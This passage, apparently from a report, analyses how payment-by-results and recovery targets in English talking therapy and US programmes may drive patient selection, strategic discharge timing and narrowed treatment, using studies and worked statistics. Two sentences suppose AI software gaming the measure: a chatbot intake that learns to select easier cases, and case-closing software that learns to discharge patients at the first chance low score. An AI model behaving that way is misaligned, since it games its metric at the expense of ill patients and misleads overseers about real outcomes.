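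Under this rule, the service would earn nothing for Ann, whose PHQ-9 score went from 10 to 9, and the full amount for Cal, whose score went from 16 to 8. Ben's score needed to fall 15 points, from 24 to 9, but it fell 12. If the local scheme measured progress in points, the service would earn 80% of the full amount for him.

Wheeler and colleagues thought this rule gave services a reason to favour more severely ill patients. Their figures roughly support this. A service had about a 21% chance of earning anything for treating a mildly depressed patient. For a severely depressed patient, it had about a 41% chance of earning something and perhaps a 23% chance of earning the full amount. The advantage would shrink, and might disappear, in an area that accepted a reliable improvement on just one questionnaire. Severely ill patients also tend to need longer treatment, which costs more.

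The published recovery rate still favoured milder cases, so a service's contract and its public target could create opposite incentives. The contract's incentive may often have been weaker. Where commissioners capped the outcomes part at 5% of the treatment price, splitting it evenly between clinical outcomes and other measures would have left only 2.5% of the price dependent on clinical outcomes.

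Wheeler and colleagues point out that selection can also develop unintentionally, through trial and improvement. For example, a service might rewrite the script for its first telephone call, see its recovery rate rise in the next quarter and keep the new script. If the script worked by putting off people with complicated problems, the manager might never find out. After several changes like this, the service would have an easier caseload even though nobody had decided to exclude anyone. Software that adjusted a chatbot's intake questions to raise later recovery scores could end up selecting easier cases in the same way.

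### Whom English services turn away

Some services publish their exclusion criteria. Livewell Southwest (2026), which provides talking therapies in Plymouth, excludes people at recent risk of harming themselves or others and people with severe diagnoses such as psychosis, bipolar disorder or an eating disorder. The national manual also directs most of these people to other services, and a specialist team can probably help them more.

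Other items on the list are harder to defend as triage. One is not having improved with earlier primary care treatment. Such patients are likely to lower the recovery rate, but a different or more intensive therapy might still help them. Another is a history of substance misuse, which, read literally, would exclude somebody who stopped drinking ten years ago. The service is more flexible about other complications. For example, if a patient has previously been under specialist mental health care, it asks the referrer to consider talking to its team first. Nothing on the list refers to targets, and a service might draw up the same list for safety reasons or because it lacked suitably trained staff.

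Records from a service in south London give an idea of how staff apply such criteria. In the first half of 2018 the service received 5,273 referrals and declined 678 of them (13%), including 50 because of drug or alcohol use. National guidance recommends considering medical detoxification for people who drink more than 15 units of alcohol a day, which is about a bottle and a half of wine. Researchers found that 50% of the drinkers the service had declined drank less than that, or 64% if people who also used drugs are included. Both figures are based on very few patients (14 and 25 respectively).

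Some of those refusals may have been sound, since a daily average can hide dangerous binges. Others look like mistakes. Clinicians sometimes wrote that a patient's drinking and mental health problems were interlinked, but CBT routinely deals with habits that keep a problem going. The service made all of these decisions from the referral or after a telephone call of about 20 minutes, without a full assessment. None of the recorded reasons concerned targets, although staff would be unlikely to write such a reason down. Refusals over drugs and alcohol made up only 0.9% of referrals, so they are unlikely to have changed the recovery rate by more than about a point.

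GPs and mental health staff complain that services send patients back and forth, calling them too complex or not complex enough. Some of them estimate that 2.1 million people in England have needs that fall between talking therapies and the community teams for severe mental illness, though this estimate is generous because it assumes that everyone who doesn't recover in talking therapy needs further help. They blame the way the NHS buys care, with one contract for mild to moderate problems, another for severe illness and little in between. A service that turned away everyone outside its contract would look much like one protecting its recovery rate, so we can't tell from refusals for complexity which is happening.

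Trends in how ill patients are at the start might be more informative. Glover, Webb and Evison (2010), in *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*, reviewed the first year of the national programme and found that 84% of the 79,310 people assessed were at caseness, compared with about 90% in the pilots. In March 2026, 96% of those who finished a course had started at caseness. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the 84% figure includes people who were assessed but never finished treatment, but they give no sign that services have filled up with people who were never ill. However, a patient who scores 10 and a patient who scores 27 are both at caseness, so services could still have shifted towards milder cases.

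Glover and colleagues also found that, among patients whose contact had ended, services had judged 12% unsuitable, mostly after treatment had begun. This share varied widely between sites, so whether a patient could stay in treatment probably depended partly on where they lived.

However, detailed assessments of patients in talking therapy services have found as many as 35% with significant psychotic experiences, 61% above the screening threshold for bipolar disorder and 69% at risk of a personality disorder. These figures are probably too high, because screening questionnaires flag many people who turn out not to have the disorder. They still suggest that services, perhaps without realising it, admit many people whom a strict reading of the exclusion lists would keep out.

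### Deprivation and wider access

Nuffield Trust's *NHS Talking Therapies (IAPT) programme* (2024), a health think tank's review of the national figures, reports that 55% of people from the least deprived tenth of areas recovered after finishing a course in 2022/23, compared with 42% from the most deprived tenth. If, for every hundred patients, a service replaced ten from the most deprived group with ten from the least deprived, its recovery rate would rise by about 1.3 percentage points. That is a third of the gain from swapping patients with severe depression for patients with mild depression, but a service can find out a patient's postcode more easily than their PHQ-9 score.

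Therapy may help people in poor areas just as much, despite the gap in recovery rates. Bad housing, unemployment and money worries contribute to depression and are usually still there after the last session. A poorer patient's score might improve by as many points as a better-off patient's and still end above the cut-off for recovery. A single national target that doesn't adjust for such differences therefore makes a service in a poor area look worse than one elsewhere that does equally good work.

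The figures show no sign that services were avoiding these patients on a large scale. Nuffield Trust reports that in 2022/23 an average of 14,611 more people from the three most deprived tenths of areas finished a course of treatment than from the three least deprived. Referrals nearly doubled, from 883,968 in 2012/13 to 1.69 million in 2019/20, and so did the number of people starting treatment. The access targets probably made services less selective by requiring them to see more people every year.

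This is reasonable evidence against widespread exclusion of poor patients, but it doesn't rule out selection on a smaller scale. Mental illness is more common in deprived areas, so even a larger difference in numbers might fall short of equal access. The total could also have grown while services shifted towards milder cases.

Some obstacles keep people out of treatment even though no service intended them to. National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, describes a qualitative study of patients on low incomes whose GPs suggested that they refer themselves for talking therapy. More than 40% did not do so. GPs saw self-referral as an advantage, but some patients felt that the suggestion dismissed their problems. In the Newham pilot, self-referral had brought in a fairer ethnic mix, so the same route into treatment may help one disadvantaged group and put off another. A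 service judged on its recovery rate has little reason to seek out people who don't refer themselves.

### Addiction treatment in Maine

A better test would compare patients before and after a payment scheme begins, with a similar group outside the scheme as a control. Researchers have done this for addiction treatment in the US state of Maine, which introduced performance contracts in the early 1990s. The state reviewed each provider's results every year and could change that provider's contract for the following year.

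Shen (2003) studied outpatients between 1991 and 1995. The state's Office of Substance Abuse paid for some of them, and only their results counted under the contracts. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for others, who served as the control group. After the contracts began, the share of state-funded clients classed as "most severe" fell by 7%, while the share among Medicaid clients rose by 2%. The effect remained after Shen allowed for other differences between clients. Shen concluded that the contracts had given providers a reason to treat clients with less severe problems.

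This is a measured change in who got treated, which is much stronger evidence than the mere existence of an incentive. It doesn't show what happened to the severe clients who were missing from outpatient programmes. Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance‐based contracting*, offered a more favourable explanation. The contracts gave providers a financial reason to refer clients who needed more intensive treatment, by making providers' income depend on whether their treatment worked. Using data from Maine, they found that referrals increased and that treatment intensity matched the severity of clients' problems better than before. They also estimated that "dumping" (getting rid of unprofitable clients) had increased, but the increase was not statistically significant.

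The two studies are easy to reconcile. A severe client disappears from the outpatient figures either by moving from weekly counselling to a more intensive programme, which is good triage, or by getting no help, which is harmful selection. Maine's contracts changed who received outpatient treatment, and at least part of the change seems to have been for the better. Neither study measured the harm to any clients whom providers turned away.

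Providers may also have misreported their results, which would have given them less need to select clients. Lu (1999), in *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive-Based Contracts in Health Care*, found evidence of gaming under the same contracts. Carlo, Benson and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, a review of American payment schemes, define gaming as falsifying outcomes in response to a payment incentive.

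Maine later introduced a second version with base payments, bonuses, penalties and quarterly reviews. Stewart, Reif and colleagues (2018), in *Incentives in a public addiction treatment system*, analysed records of 38,932 clients from 2005 to 2012 and compared programmes with and without the incentives. They found no sign of selection, since clients' problems became more severe over time in both groups, with no significant difference between them. But waiting times also got longer in both groups, even though the contract paid programmes to shorten them. If the incentives were too weak to shorten waiting times, they were unlikely to affect who was admitted, so the result doesn't rule out selection under stronger incentives.

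Carlo and colleagues found 17 American payment schemes for mental health or addiction treatment that researchers had compared with a control group. Researchers had checked only eight of these schemes for gaming or selection, with mixed results. In Delaware, for instance, clients appeared to become more severely ill after the state began paying addiction programmes for keeping them in treatment.

The clearest sign of providers dropping patients comes from kidney dialysis. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, scores dialysis centres on quality and changes the criteria every year. In *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay*, Bertuzzi, Eliason and colleagues used these changes to separate the effect of the score from the effect of better care. Patients who would lower their centre's score were 14.3% to 71.5% more likely to move to another centre, and where they went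 often suggested that they had not wanted to move. Centres also put in more effort under some conditions. Dialysis is very different from talking therapy, but this result shows that providers can respond to a quality score by dropping patients they are already treating.

### England's drug recovery pilots

The closest English test of paying for outcomes took place in drug treatment. From April 2012 to March 2014, eight areas tied payments to providers to clients' progress towards abstinence, lower offending, and better health and wellbeing. Three areas tied the whole payment to results, four tied 20% to 30%, and one tied 10%. These were much stronger incentives than the 5% in some talking therapy contracts. Critics had warned that providers would pick the clients most likely to succeed. As a partial safeguard, a local assessment service recorded how complex each client's problems were, and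 the areas used this to set the price.

In *Does paying service providers by results improve recovery outcomes for drug misusers*, Jones, Pierce and colleagues compared the eight pilot areas with 143 others over the two years before and the two years after the scheme began. They had records of more than 303,000 "treatment journeys", or continuous periods of contact with services. Clients in the pilot areas became more complex relative to clients elsewhere, the opposite of what the critics had feared.

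| Share of clients | Pilot areas, before | Pilot areas, after | Other areas, before | Other areas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used opiates | 61.6% | 64.1% | 66.3% | 62.5% |
| Used crack cocaine | 23.9% | 26.3% | 31.4% | 29.6% |
| Also received mental health care | 14.6% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 17.1% |
| Used cannabis | 35.7% | 30.8% | 29.8% | 32.1% |

This is good evidence against large-scale selection, with two reservations. First, assessors may have recorded complexity more thoroughly than before because it affected the price. Second, the figures cover everyone who came forward, including people who never started treatment. The share who started fell from 98% to 92% in the pilot areas, while it rose slightly elsewhere. Jones and colleagues found that the fall disappeared when they left out one area. They attributed it to how that area delivered its services, but we can't tell from the table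 whether the people there who didn't start treatment were the harder cases.

Mason, Sutton and colleagues evaluated the early phase of the scheme across England's 149 commissioning areas in *The impact of paying treatment providers for outcomes*. Clients in the pilot areas also became 0.9 percentage points more likely to decline to continue treatment. That might reflect pressure from providers, but clients may equally have disliked the extra layer of assessment, which also seems to have lengthened waits.

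The effects on clients' recovery were mixed. At their latest review, 27% of clients in the pilot areas said they were using no illicit drugs or alcohol, up from 22% before the scheme, while the figure elsewhere fell from 23% to 22%. But the share who successfully completed treatment within a year fell from 34% to 24% in the pilot areas and rose from 27% to 29% elsewhere. Jones and colleagues found no significant effect on deaths, housing, or recorded theft and similar crimes, though the estimate for deaths was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

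Among clients who completed treatment within six months, the share who did not return within the following year rose from 82% to 90% in the pilot areas and from 85% to 86% elsewhere. Providers earned the most for clients who completed treatment and did not return. Jones and colleagues suggest that services may have delayed recording a treatment as complete until a relapse seemed less likely.

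## Discharge timing: when treatment ends

Therapists also have a large say in when treatment ends. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session, and the last scores on file decide whether the course counts as a recovery. Patients can stop whenever they like, but the therapist usually suggests finishing, and the therapist knows the cut-offs and has just seen the week's scores. *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)* explains that the official figures use an earlier score if there is no form from the final session. A service could therefore also affect the result by not asking for a last form.

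The recovery rate does not distinguish between different reasons a course of therapy can end on a low score. The patient may be well, in which case next week's score would probably be low too. The patient may have had a good fortnight and be discharged while still ill. Or therapy may have stopped helping weeks ago, and the therapist kept booking sessions until the score happened to dip, using appointments that people on the waiting list needed.

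### How a chance dip becomes a recovery

Fay, another invented patient, has little anxiety. Her depression averages 11 on the PHQ-9, just above the cut-off, and therapy makes no difference to it. Her score varies randomly from week to week, with a standard deviation of 2 points. This is realistic, since the Doncaster pilot's standard deviation of 6.2 and a reliability of 0.9 give an error of 6.2 × √(1 − 0.9) = 1.96.

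If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that any one of Fay's scores is 9 or less is

Φ((9.5 − 11) ÷ 2) = Φ(−0.75) = 23%

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, and 9.5 is the boundary between a score of 9 and a score of 10. The chance of at least one such score in six independent readings is

1 − (1 − 0.227)⁶ = 79%

A service that always ended treatment at a fixed session would count 23% of patients like Fay as recovered. A service that ended treatment at the first score of 9 or less, within six sessions, would count 79% as recovered, though it had helped none of them. Those patients' final scores would average about 8.3, nearly three points better than their usual scores.

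Reliable recovery also requires the PHQ-9 score to fall by at least 6 points, which makes Fay much less likely to count as recovered by luck. If her first score was 11, she needs a score of 5 or lower, and her chance of getting that at least once in six readings is only about 2%. But her first score was also partly luck, and a high one would make a 6-point fall more likely. Her chance is 14% when averaged over all the first scores that would have put her at caseness.

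The extra requirement makes no difference for Gus, who first scored 16 and has improved to a steady 11. He is still a clinical case, and his true improvement of 5 points is too small to count as reliable. But any score of 9 or less is at least 7 points below 16, so a single dip that low counts as a reliable recovery. The requirement also makes no difference for anyone else whose first score was 15 or more.

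| | Chance of success at one fixed session | Chance if treatment ends at the first success in six sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fay, recovery | 23% | 79% |
| Fay, reliable recovery | 3% | 14% |
| Gus, reliable recovery | 23% | 79% |

These figures are simplified. Scores from neighbouring weeks aren't independent, because the PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks and a bad patch can last much longer. This makes a dip within six sessions less likely than 79%. Patients who are also anxious need a low GAD-7 score in the same week, which lowers the chance further. But people's moods vary by more than measurement error, and many courses last longer than six sessions, both of which make a dip more likely. Few therapists would end treatment at the first low score, but software that was trained on final scores and decided when to close a case might learn to.

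The same arithmetic penalises therapists who carry on after a patient has recovered. A patient who has truly improved to an average score of 8 has a 23% chance of scoring 10 or more at any extra session, and counts as a failure if that session is their last. Extra sessions to prevent a relapse may help the patient, but they can only lower the service's recovery rate, and they take up appointments that could go towards its target for completed courses.

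### What therapists are told about ending treatment

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018) lists practices that improve a service's figures without benefiting patients, such as discharging people as soon as they reach the recovery threshold. Before discharging a patient, therapists should make sure the patient has learned enough to stay well and has a plan for setbacks. A patient whose symptom scores are low but whose everyday life is still difficult may need more sessions.

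NHS England also tells services not to set arbitrary limits on the number of sessions. High-intensity treatment generally takes 12 to 20. It says therapists should offer an initial number, review progress, and continue if the patient hasn't recovered and there is reason to expect further improvement. This is sensible, but therapists in a busy clinic could easily end up continuing while the score is above the cut-off and stopping once it falls below. A therapist who does this will sometimes end treatment during a temporary dip in the score, even without considering the service's figures.

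*Incentives in Healthcare Systems* reports that, well before payment depended on outcomes, services used the cut-offs to help decide how long patients stayed in treatment. If treatment tended to end when patients' scores were near the cut-off, that would not by itself show that money had influenced the decision.

Patients can cross the recovery cut-offs well before they get the full benefit of treatment. NHS England describes a trial of therapy for social anxiety disorder in which most patients had recovered on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 by the midpoint. They showed a marked fall in disability and a high recovery rate on a social anxiety questionnaire only after the full course. Therapists who looked only at the two general questionnaires would be tempted to stop halfway. The official figures should use the social anxiety questionnaire for these patients, but they use the GAD-7 when it is missing.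 A service that fails to collect the social anxiety questionnaire can therefore record a recovery sooner.

Some managers have tried to influence discharge decisions directly. Wright, Watson and Tendeter (2016), in *Improving the NHS England Reported IAPT Recovery Rate for Richmond Wellbeing*, describe a project at a London service that aimed for a recovery rate above 52% by the end of 2015. Its plans included monitoring recovery weekly, showing the rates to the whole team and using a review form for patients discharged without recovering. The recovery rate rose and remained higher.

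A form like this might prompt a therapist to offer more help to a patient who would benefit. It also makes discharging a patient on a score of 10 more trouble than discharging one on a score of 9. The project tracked waiting times, drop-outs and hours of contact, but its listed measures did not include patients' health after discharge. The higher recovery rate could have come from better treatment, better-timed endings or both. The same explanations could apply to a service that, according to NHS England, reviewed the notes of everyone who had not recovered, changed its practice and raised its recovery rate from the mid-40s to the mid-60s.

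The evidence that services in England deliberately time discharges comes mainly from staff reports. In one account, relayed by the British Sociological Association, a therapist described pressure to discharge patients as recovered and said they often returned within weeks.

### Session numbers and final scores

Courses of treatment have got slightly longer, but they would probably have got shorter if services had increasingly been discharging patients at the first low score. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25* gives an average of 8.4 sessions, up from 8.2 the year before, and its *Performance October 2025* gives 8.5 for that month. The recovery rate rose from 50.1% to 50.5% between 2023/24 and 2024/25.

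Longer courses might mean that patients are getting fuller treatment, which was one purpose of extra government money from 2024. They might also mean that therapists are waiting for scores to dip before ending treatment. The average number of sessions can't distinguish between these explanations. Nor would a simple comparison of recovered and unrecovered patients, because people who get better quickly need fewer sessions. The current average is still below the nine to ten sessions that NHS England associates with the best results for a service as a whole. For many patients, finishing too early is probably a bigger problem than staying too long.

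A more direct test would compare final scores with scores from the middle of treatment. If therapists were timing discharge to improve the recovery figures, 8s and 9s would be unusually common among final scores, and 10s and 11s unusually rare. No study of the programme seems to have published such a count. Even a cluster just below the cut-off could have an innocent explanation, because patients often end treatment themselves when they feel well enough.

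The closest available evidence comes from *How durable is the effect of low intensity CBT for depression* (Ali, Rhodes and colleagues, 2017), which recruited 439 people who had recovered after low-intensity treatment at one service in West Yorkshire. All of them had agreed with their practitioner to finish. Their average final PHQ-9 score was 3.4, and more than two thirds scored 4 or less. If most of these recoveries had been chance dips in score like Fay's, the average would have been closer to 8. The 439 volunteers, out of 2,100 eligible patients, had only slightly better final scores than the rest. At this service, at least, most patients counted as recovered seem to have been well below the cut-off when they left.

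### Relapse after discharge

The patients in West Yorkshire then filled in both questionnaires every month for up to a year. Ali and colleagues counted a relapse when either score was back above its cut-off and at least 5 points higher than at the last session. Within the year, 53% relapsed. Of those who relapsed, 49% had done so by the second month and 79% by the sixth. About 80% of patients who had left with a PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9 relapsed within the year, and at any given time they were nearly twice as likely to relapse as those who had left with 4 or less.

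Shehzad Ali concluded that "some patients are being discharged too soon", according to Medical Xpress' *Many NHS patients experience relapse of depression and anxiety problems after discharge* (2017). This is plausible, but the study did not test it, because it did not assign similar patients to longer or shorter treatment. The number of sessions also did not predict who relapsed. Depression often returns no matter when treatment ends, and about half of people who have had one episode have another.

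Monthly measurement also creates Fay's problem in reverse. Suppose she leaves with a score of 8 while her true level is still 11. A score of 13 or more would count as a relapse, and she has a 23% chance of scoring that high in any one month and a 95% chance of doing so at least once in twelve months. Some patients with higher final scores who are counted as relapsed may therefore never have got better, a possibility that Ali and colleagues raise themselves. This hardly excuses the service, which would have discharged them while they were still ill.

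Chance can't explain most of the other relapses, so many people who were properly well at discharge did not stay well. Someone whose true PHQ-9 score stays at 4 has less than a 4% chance of appearing to relapse on that questionnaire during the year. But even if every patient who left with a score of 5 to 9 relapsed, about three in ten of the rest must also have relapsed for the overall rate to reach 53%.

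Ali and colleagues recommend continuing treatment until both scores are below 5 and checking on patients afterwards. They cite an earlier review in which continuing CBT after the main course reduced the risk of relapse by up to 29% over a year, compared with assessment alone. That comparison is better evidence for longer treatment than the relapse rate is. They also estimate that, even on optimistic assumptions, only about 20% of people who start low-intensity treatment recover and are still well a year later.

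There is little other research on what happens after discharge. *The journey to recovery following discharge from NHS Talking Therapy Services* (Nawaz and Faija, 2023) found only seven papers published since the programme began. In those papers, an uneven response to treatment was one predictor of relapse. Patients with uneven scores are also the most likely to be discharged during a temporary dip in symptoms, though they may relapse simply because their conditions are less stable.

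### Patients who come back

Nawaz and Faija report that about 27% of all therapy sessions at one service went to returning patients. Burke and colleagues followed patients in Norfolk and Waveney from their referral in 2019/20 until March 2023. Of the 2,007 who had recovered, 39.4% were referred again at least once, to talking therapy or specialist mental health services, compared with 53.1% of the 1,586 who had not recovered.

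The gap of 14 percentage points suggests that recovery at discharge reflects some lasting improvement. If it mostly depended on measuring people in a good week, the two groups should have returned at more similar rates. But the gap is modest, and some of it probably reflects how ill people were to begin with.

Re-referral is also a poor measure of relapse. The records don't show whether people came back with the same problem, and they miss people who relapsed but moved away, went to a charity or didn't ask for help. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period. Coming back may be a good sign, since therapists are supposed to encourage patients to get in touch if their symptoms return.

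### Job-training agencies in the United States

The best-measured case of organisations timing their results comes from the Job Training Partnership Act, a former US federal programme for disadvantaged workers. It rewarded local agencies, but not their individual staff, for meeting performance standards, such as the share of trainees employed when they formally left. Agencies had some choice about when trainees formally left, and so about which year's figures included them.

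Suppose the standard is 60% and 55 of the 100 trainees due to leave this year have jobs. The agency can pass without helping anyone else find work by keeping nine of the jobless trainees on its books until next year (55 out of 91 is 60.4%). If 65 of the 100 have jobs, the agency can instead discharge eight extra jobless trainees now and still pass (65 out of 108 is 60.2%), which makes next year's standard easier to meet but doesn't help those trainees find work.

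Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that training agencies reported their results strategically to increase their awards. They then examined whether this only changed the accounting or also took staff time and other resources away from useful work. They found that it had a negative effect on the programme's true goal, which harmed trainees. This is stronger evidence than any available on discharge timing in English talking therapy, because it covers both what the agencies did and the harm that resulted.

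This kind of behaviour is hard to detect because organisations hide it. Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, suggest comparing how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after it starts to carry rewards. If organisations are improving their figures without improving their results, the correlation should weaken. They found evidence of this in data from a public-sector organisation. Researchers could apply the same test in England by checking whether final scores predicted patients' later health less well after April 2018, when payment began to depend on outcomes. This would require health data from well after discharge, which services don't routinely collect.

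The American evidence has a weakness too. In a later book chapter, Courty and Marschke warn that earlier studies of the programme, including their own from 2004, relied on federal guidelines that gave an incomplete and possibly misleading picture of the incentives agencies faced.

Therapy services have less room to keep a case open until the result is favourable. NHS England tells them not to leave one open for more than three months without clinical contact, partly because idle cases make the outcome data less accurate. But therapists also have less need to wait, because a PHQ-9 score fluctuates from week to week far more than a person's employment does.

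### The case for measuring at every session

The weekly scores that make all this possible are also among the programme's best features because, as the pilots showed, they keep missing data low. NHS England counts the few patients without a final score as not recovered, so a service can't gain by losing the results of patients who did badly.

Weekly symptom scores also help therapists decide when to change the approach for a patient who is stuck, and when to plan the end of treatment for a patient whose scores have stayed low. Fixing the number of sessions would prevent anyone from timing the end of treatment to a temporary dip in scores, but it would keep some people in therapy after they were well and end it for others while they were still improving.

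NHS England has some evidence that this works. When therapists use the questionnaire designed for the patient's particular anxiety disorder, patients have better outcomes and report a greater fall in disability. Services that more often step up patients who have not recovered have higher overall recovery rates. These therapists and services may also differ from others in ways such as training or staffing, so the comparisons don't prove that the measurement caused the better results.

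The timing problem arises because the therapist uses a patient's latest score to decide whether to end treatment, and if treatment ends, the programme judges the service on that same score.

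## Treatment content and questionnaire answers

A recovery target can also change what happens in therapy sessions. Suppose a patient's PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 8. The therapist may have treated the depression well. Or the therapist may have worked on sleep, appetite and the other symptoms on the form, but never got to the bereavement that brought the patient in. Or the patient may feel much the same but have given lower answers because the therapist seemed to be hoping for them. In all three cases, the programme records a reliable recovery as long as the anxiety score is low too. The recovery rate therefore can't show whether a target has improved treatment, narrowed it to the symptoms on the questionnaires, or changed patients' answers without changing their health.

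### Seven London services

The most detailed evidence of improvement comes from Saunders, Cape and colleagues (2020), in *Improvement in IAPT outcomes over time*. They analysed the records of 87,963 patients whom seven London services treated between 2012/13 and 2018/19. All the patients started at caseness and had at least two treatment sessions. Over the seven years, the shares who recovered and who reliably improved both went up, and the treatment itself changed:

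- After an early dip, the average number of sessions rose slightly. The time between the first and last session fell after 2014/15, so sessions were probably coming closer together.
- Patients missed fewer appointments without warning.
- Staff recorded which problem they were treating far more often. About 45% of records lacked this in 2012/13, and fewer than 10% did in 2018/19.
- Services cancelled more appointments, up from 0.28 per patient to 0.39.

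Saunders and colleagues compared individual patients, allowing for how ill they were at the start and which service treated them. Patients who had more sessions were more likely to recover. Among patients with the same number of sessions, those who had them over fewer weeks did better. Patients who missed or cancelled more appointments did worse. Apart from the missed and cancelled appointments, these differences look like differences in the quality of care.

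Some managers at the services said they had removed arbitrary caps on the number of sessions, especially for high-intensity treatment. Some had rewritten their text reminders to mention the other patients who were waiting, or had offered video calls to people who struggled to attend. Two services introduced "recovery consultations", in which a line manager and a therapist met every six months to compare patients who had recovered with patients who hadn't. They then agreed on objectives, such as training in a particular disorder, which might help patients recover, or help with entering data correctly, which might only improve the figures.

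The services' patients had also become slightly less ill. Their average first PHQ-9 score fell from 15.9 to 15.2 over the period, and their average first GAD-7 score from 14.3 to 14.0. Gyani, Shafran and colleagues (2013), in *Enhancing Recovery Rates*, provide figures for a rough estimate of how much this matters. Among patients from the programme's first year, each extra point on the first PHQ-9 lowered the log-odds of reliable recovery (the logarithm of the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering) by 0.080. Each extra point on the first GAD-7 lowered them by 0.047. The London patients' lower scores would therefore have raised the log-odds by

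0.7 × 0.080 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.070

which is enough to lift a recovery rate from 45% to about 46.7%. The national recovery rate rose by nearly seven points between early 2015 and 2018/19, so a similar drift across the country would explain only about a quarter of the rise. Saunders and colleagues also found that allowing for first scores did not change their results.

Patients who started with higher PHQ-9 scores were less likely to recover or to show reliable improvement. Those who started with higher GAD-7 scores were also less likely to recover, but they were more likely to show reliable improvement, probably because a high score has more room to fall.

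None of this proves that extra sessions caused the recoveries. People who feel therapy is working have a reason to keep coming, so improvement may lead to more sessions as well as the reverse. Severe depression makes it hard to leave the house, so a missed appointment may mean that somebody is getting worse. Patients whose sessions stretch over many months may have chaotic jobs or physical illnesses that also slow their recovery. The study had no control group, and the researchers didn't check whether patients' problems had become simpler in ways that their first scores don't capture. Several of the researchers also worked for the services they were studying.

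Closely spaced sessions may not be typical of the country either, since patients elsewhere have often waited weeks for a second appointment. GPs and other experts suggested to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that local areas were rushing first appointments to meet the waiting-time targets but had no similar incentive to offer the second one promptly. If so, the waiting-time targets were making the recovery target harder to meet, because long gaps between sessions go with poorer recovery.

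### Problem descriptors

Many London records lack what the programme calls a problem descriptor, a diagnostic code for the patient's main problem, such as social anxiety disorder. The code matters because guidelines recommend different treatments for different problems. According to Clark, 39% of patients had no recorded diagnosis in the programme's first year.

*Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, which Clark and five colleagues published in the *Lancet* in 2018, compared the services of 211 local areas in 2014/15. The share of patients with a problem descriptor ranged from none to all. Rates of reliable recovery were higher in areas that recorded a descriptor for more of their patients, gave more sessions, treated a larger share of the people referred, and had shorter waits and fewer missed appointments.

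The researchers then checked whether areas that changed their practice between 2014/15 and 2015/16 also changed their results. After allowing for the other factors, they found that:

- a rise of ten percentage points in recorded descriptors went with a rise of about 0.4 points in reliable recovery
- a fall of one point in missed appointments went with a rise of about 0.5 points
- a change in the average number of sessions had no clear effect.

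Together, the factors accounted for 22% of the variation in how much areas' reliable recovery rates changed, and 33% for reliable improvement. Clark's team argued that this supports a causal explanation, because a hidden factor is unlikely to produce the same pattern both between areas and within one area over time. That is a fair point, but a capable new manager, for instance, could produce both patterns by getting staff to fill in the codes and also improve their therapy.

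The London records are a better test of the descriptors because they cover individual patients. Once Saunders and colleagues allowed for the other factors, a missing descriptor no longer predicted whether a patient recovered, though it still predicted a lower chance of reliable improvement. They point out that a therapist may have understood the problem but forgotten to enter the code. The London services trained staff in diagnosis, but they also sent reminder emails and had prompts added to the computer system. A therapist can respond to a prompt by entering a code without understanding the patient any better. If managers push hard enough for complete records, completeness will become a poorer sign of careful assessment.

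Fuller coding can also change how the programme measures recovery, because it lets services replace the GAD-7 with questionnaires for specific anxiety disorders. A service that starts recording these codes may then judge some patients on different questions, so its recovery rates before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

### Following the guidelines

Gyani and colleagues studied 19,395 patients who finished treatment at 32 services between October 2008 and September 2009. Two of the four authors, David Clark and the economist Richard Layard, had helped found the programme. Overall, 40.3% of patients reliably recovered, and the rate ranged from 23.9% to 56.5% across services.

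Guidelines recommended CBT but not counselling for generalised anxiety disorder (constant, hard-to-control worry), and both for mild to moderate depression. Many patients with generalised anxiety disorder had received counselling anyway, which allowed a comparison of the two treatments.

| Main problem | Reliable recovery with CBT | Reliable recovery with counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 54.2% | 39.7% |
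| Mixed anxiety and depression | 39.2% | 34.4% |
| Depression | 40.0% | 38.3% |

After Gyani and colleagues adjusted for patients' first scores and any earlier low-intensity treatment, the odds of reliable recovery were higher with CBT than with counselling, by 69% for generalised anxiety disorder and 32% for mixed anxiety and depression. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its table and the raw rates support the order given here.) There was no clear difference for depression. These results fit the guidelines, so a service that followed the guidelines to meet its target would probably have helped its patients too. But nobody assigned patients to treatments at random, and those who received counselling may have differed in other ways.

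The same data show how the two-session rule can mislead. Some patients with mixed anxiety and depression worked through self-help materials with a practitioner's guidance, and others did so alone. Among those seen at least twice, 35.3% of the guided patients and 35.4% of the unguided ones reliably recovered. This comparison excluded the many unguided patients who took the materials home after one session and never returned. When Gyani and colleagues counted people seen only once as not having recovered, the rates were 25% with guidance and 11% without.

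That assumption is harsh, because a few people presumably got better with the workbook and saw no need to come back. Still, a manager who looked only at the official figures would have had no reason to pay for the guidance. A service relying on the recovery rate could therefore have chosen a worse treatment without anyone trying to game the figures.

### CBT and counselling

Critics worry that the target has pushed therapists towards whatever lowers a symptom score. *Access, accountability, and the proliferation of psychological therapy* argues that the PHQ-9 suits CBT because both treat depression as a distinct, measurable problem. A CBT therapist often plans sessions around particular symptoms, while a person-centred counsellor follows what the client wants to talk about and treats the relationship between them as part of the therapy. If the client decides to leave an unhappy marriage,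 the decision may help them a great deal without lowering their PHQ-9 score for months.

*Slaves to the machine*, an article in the magazine of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), collects complaints of this kind. Gillian Proctor, who runs a counselling course at the University of Leeds, and her research team interviewed 15 counsellors in the programme. The counsellors said the questionnaires took up valuable session time and got in the way of their relationship with clients. Two other researchers interviewed ten counsellors and managers at charities and found that staff had started to talk about diagnoses and reducing symptoms, even at charities that had no contract with the programme. This evidence comes from interviews with a few staff, and it appeared in the magazine of the profession that feels under pressure.

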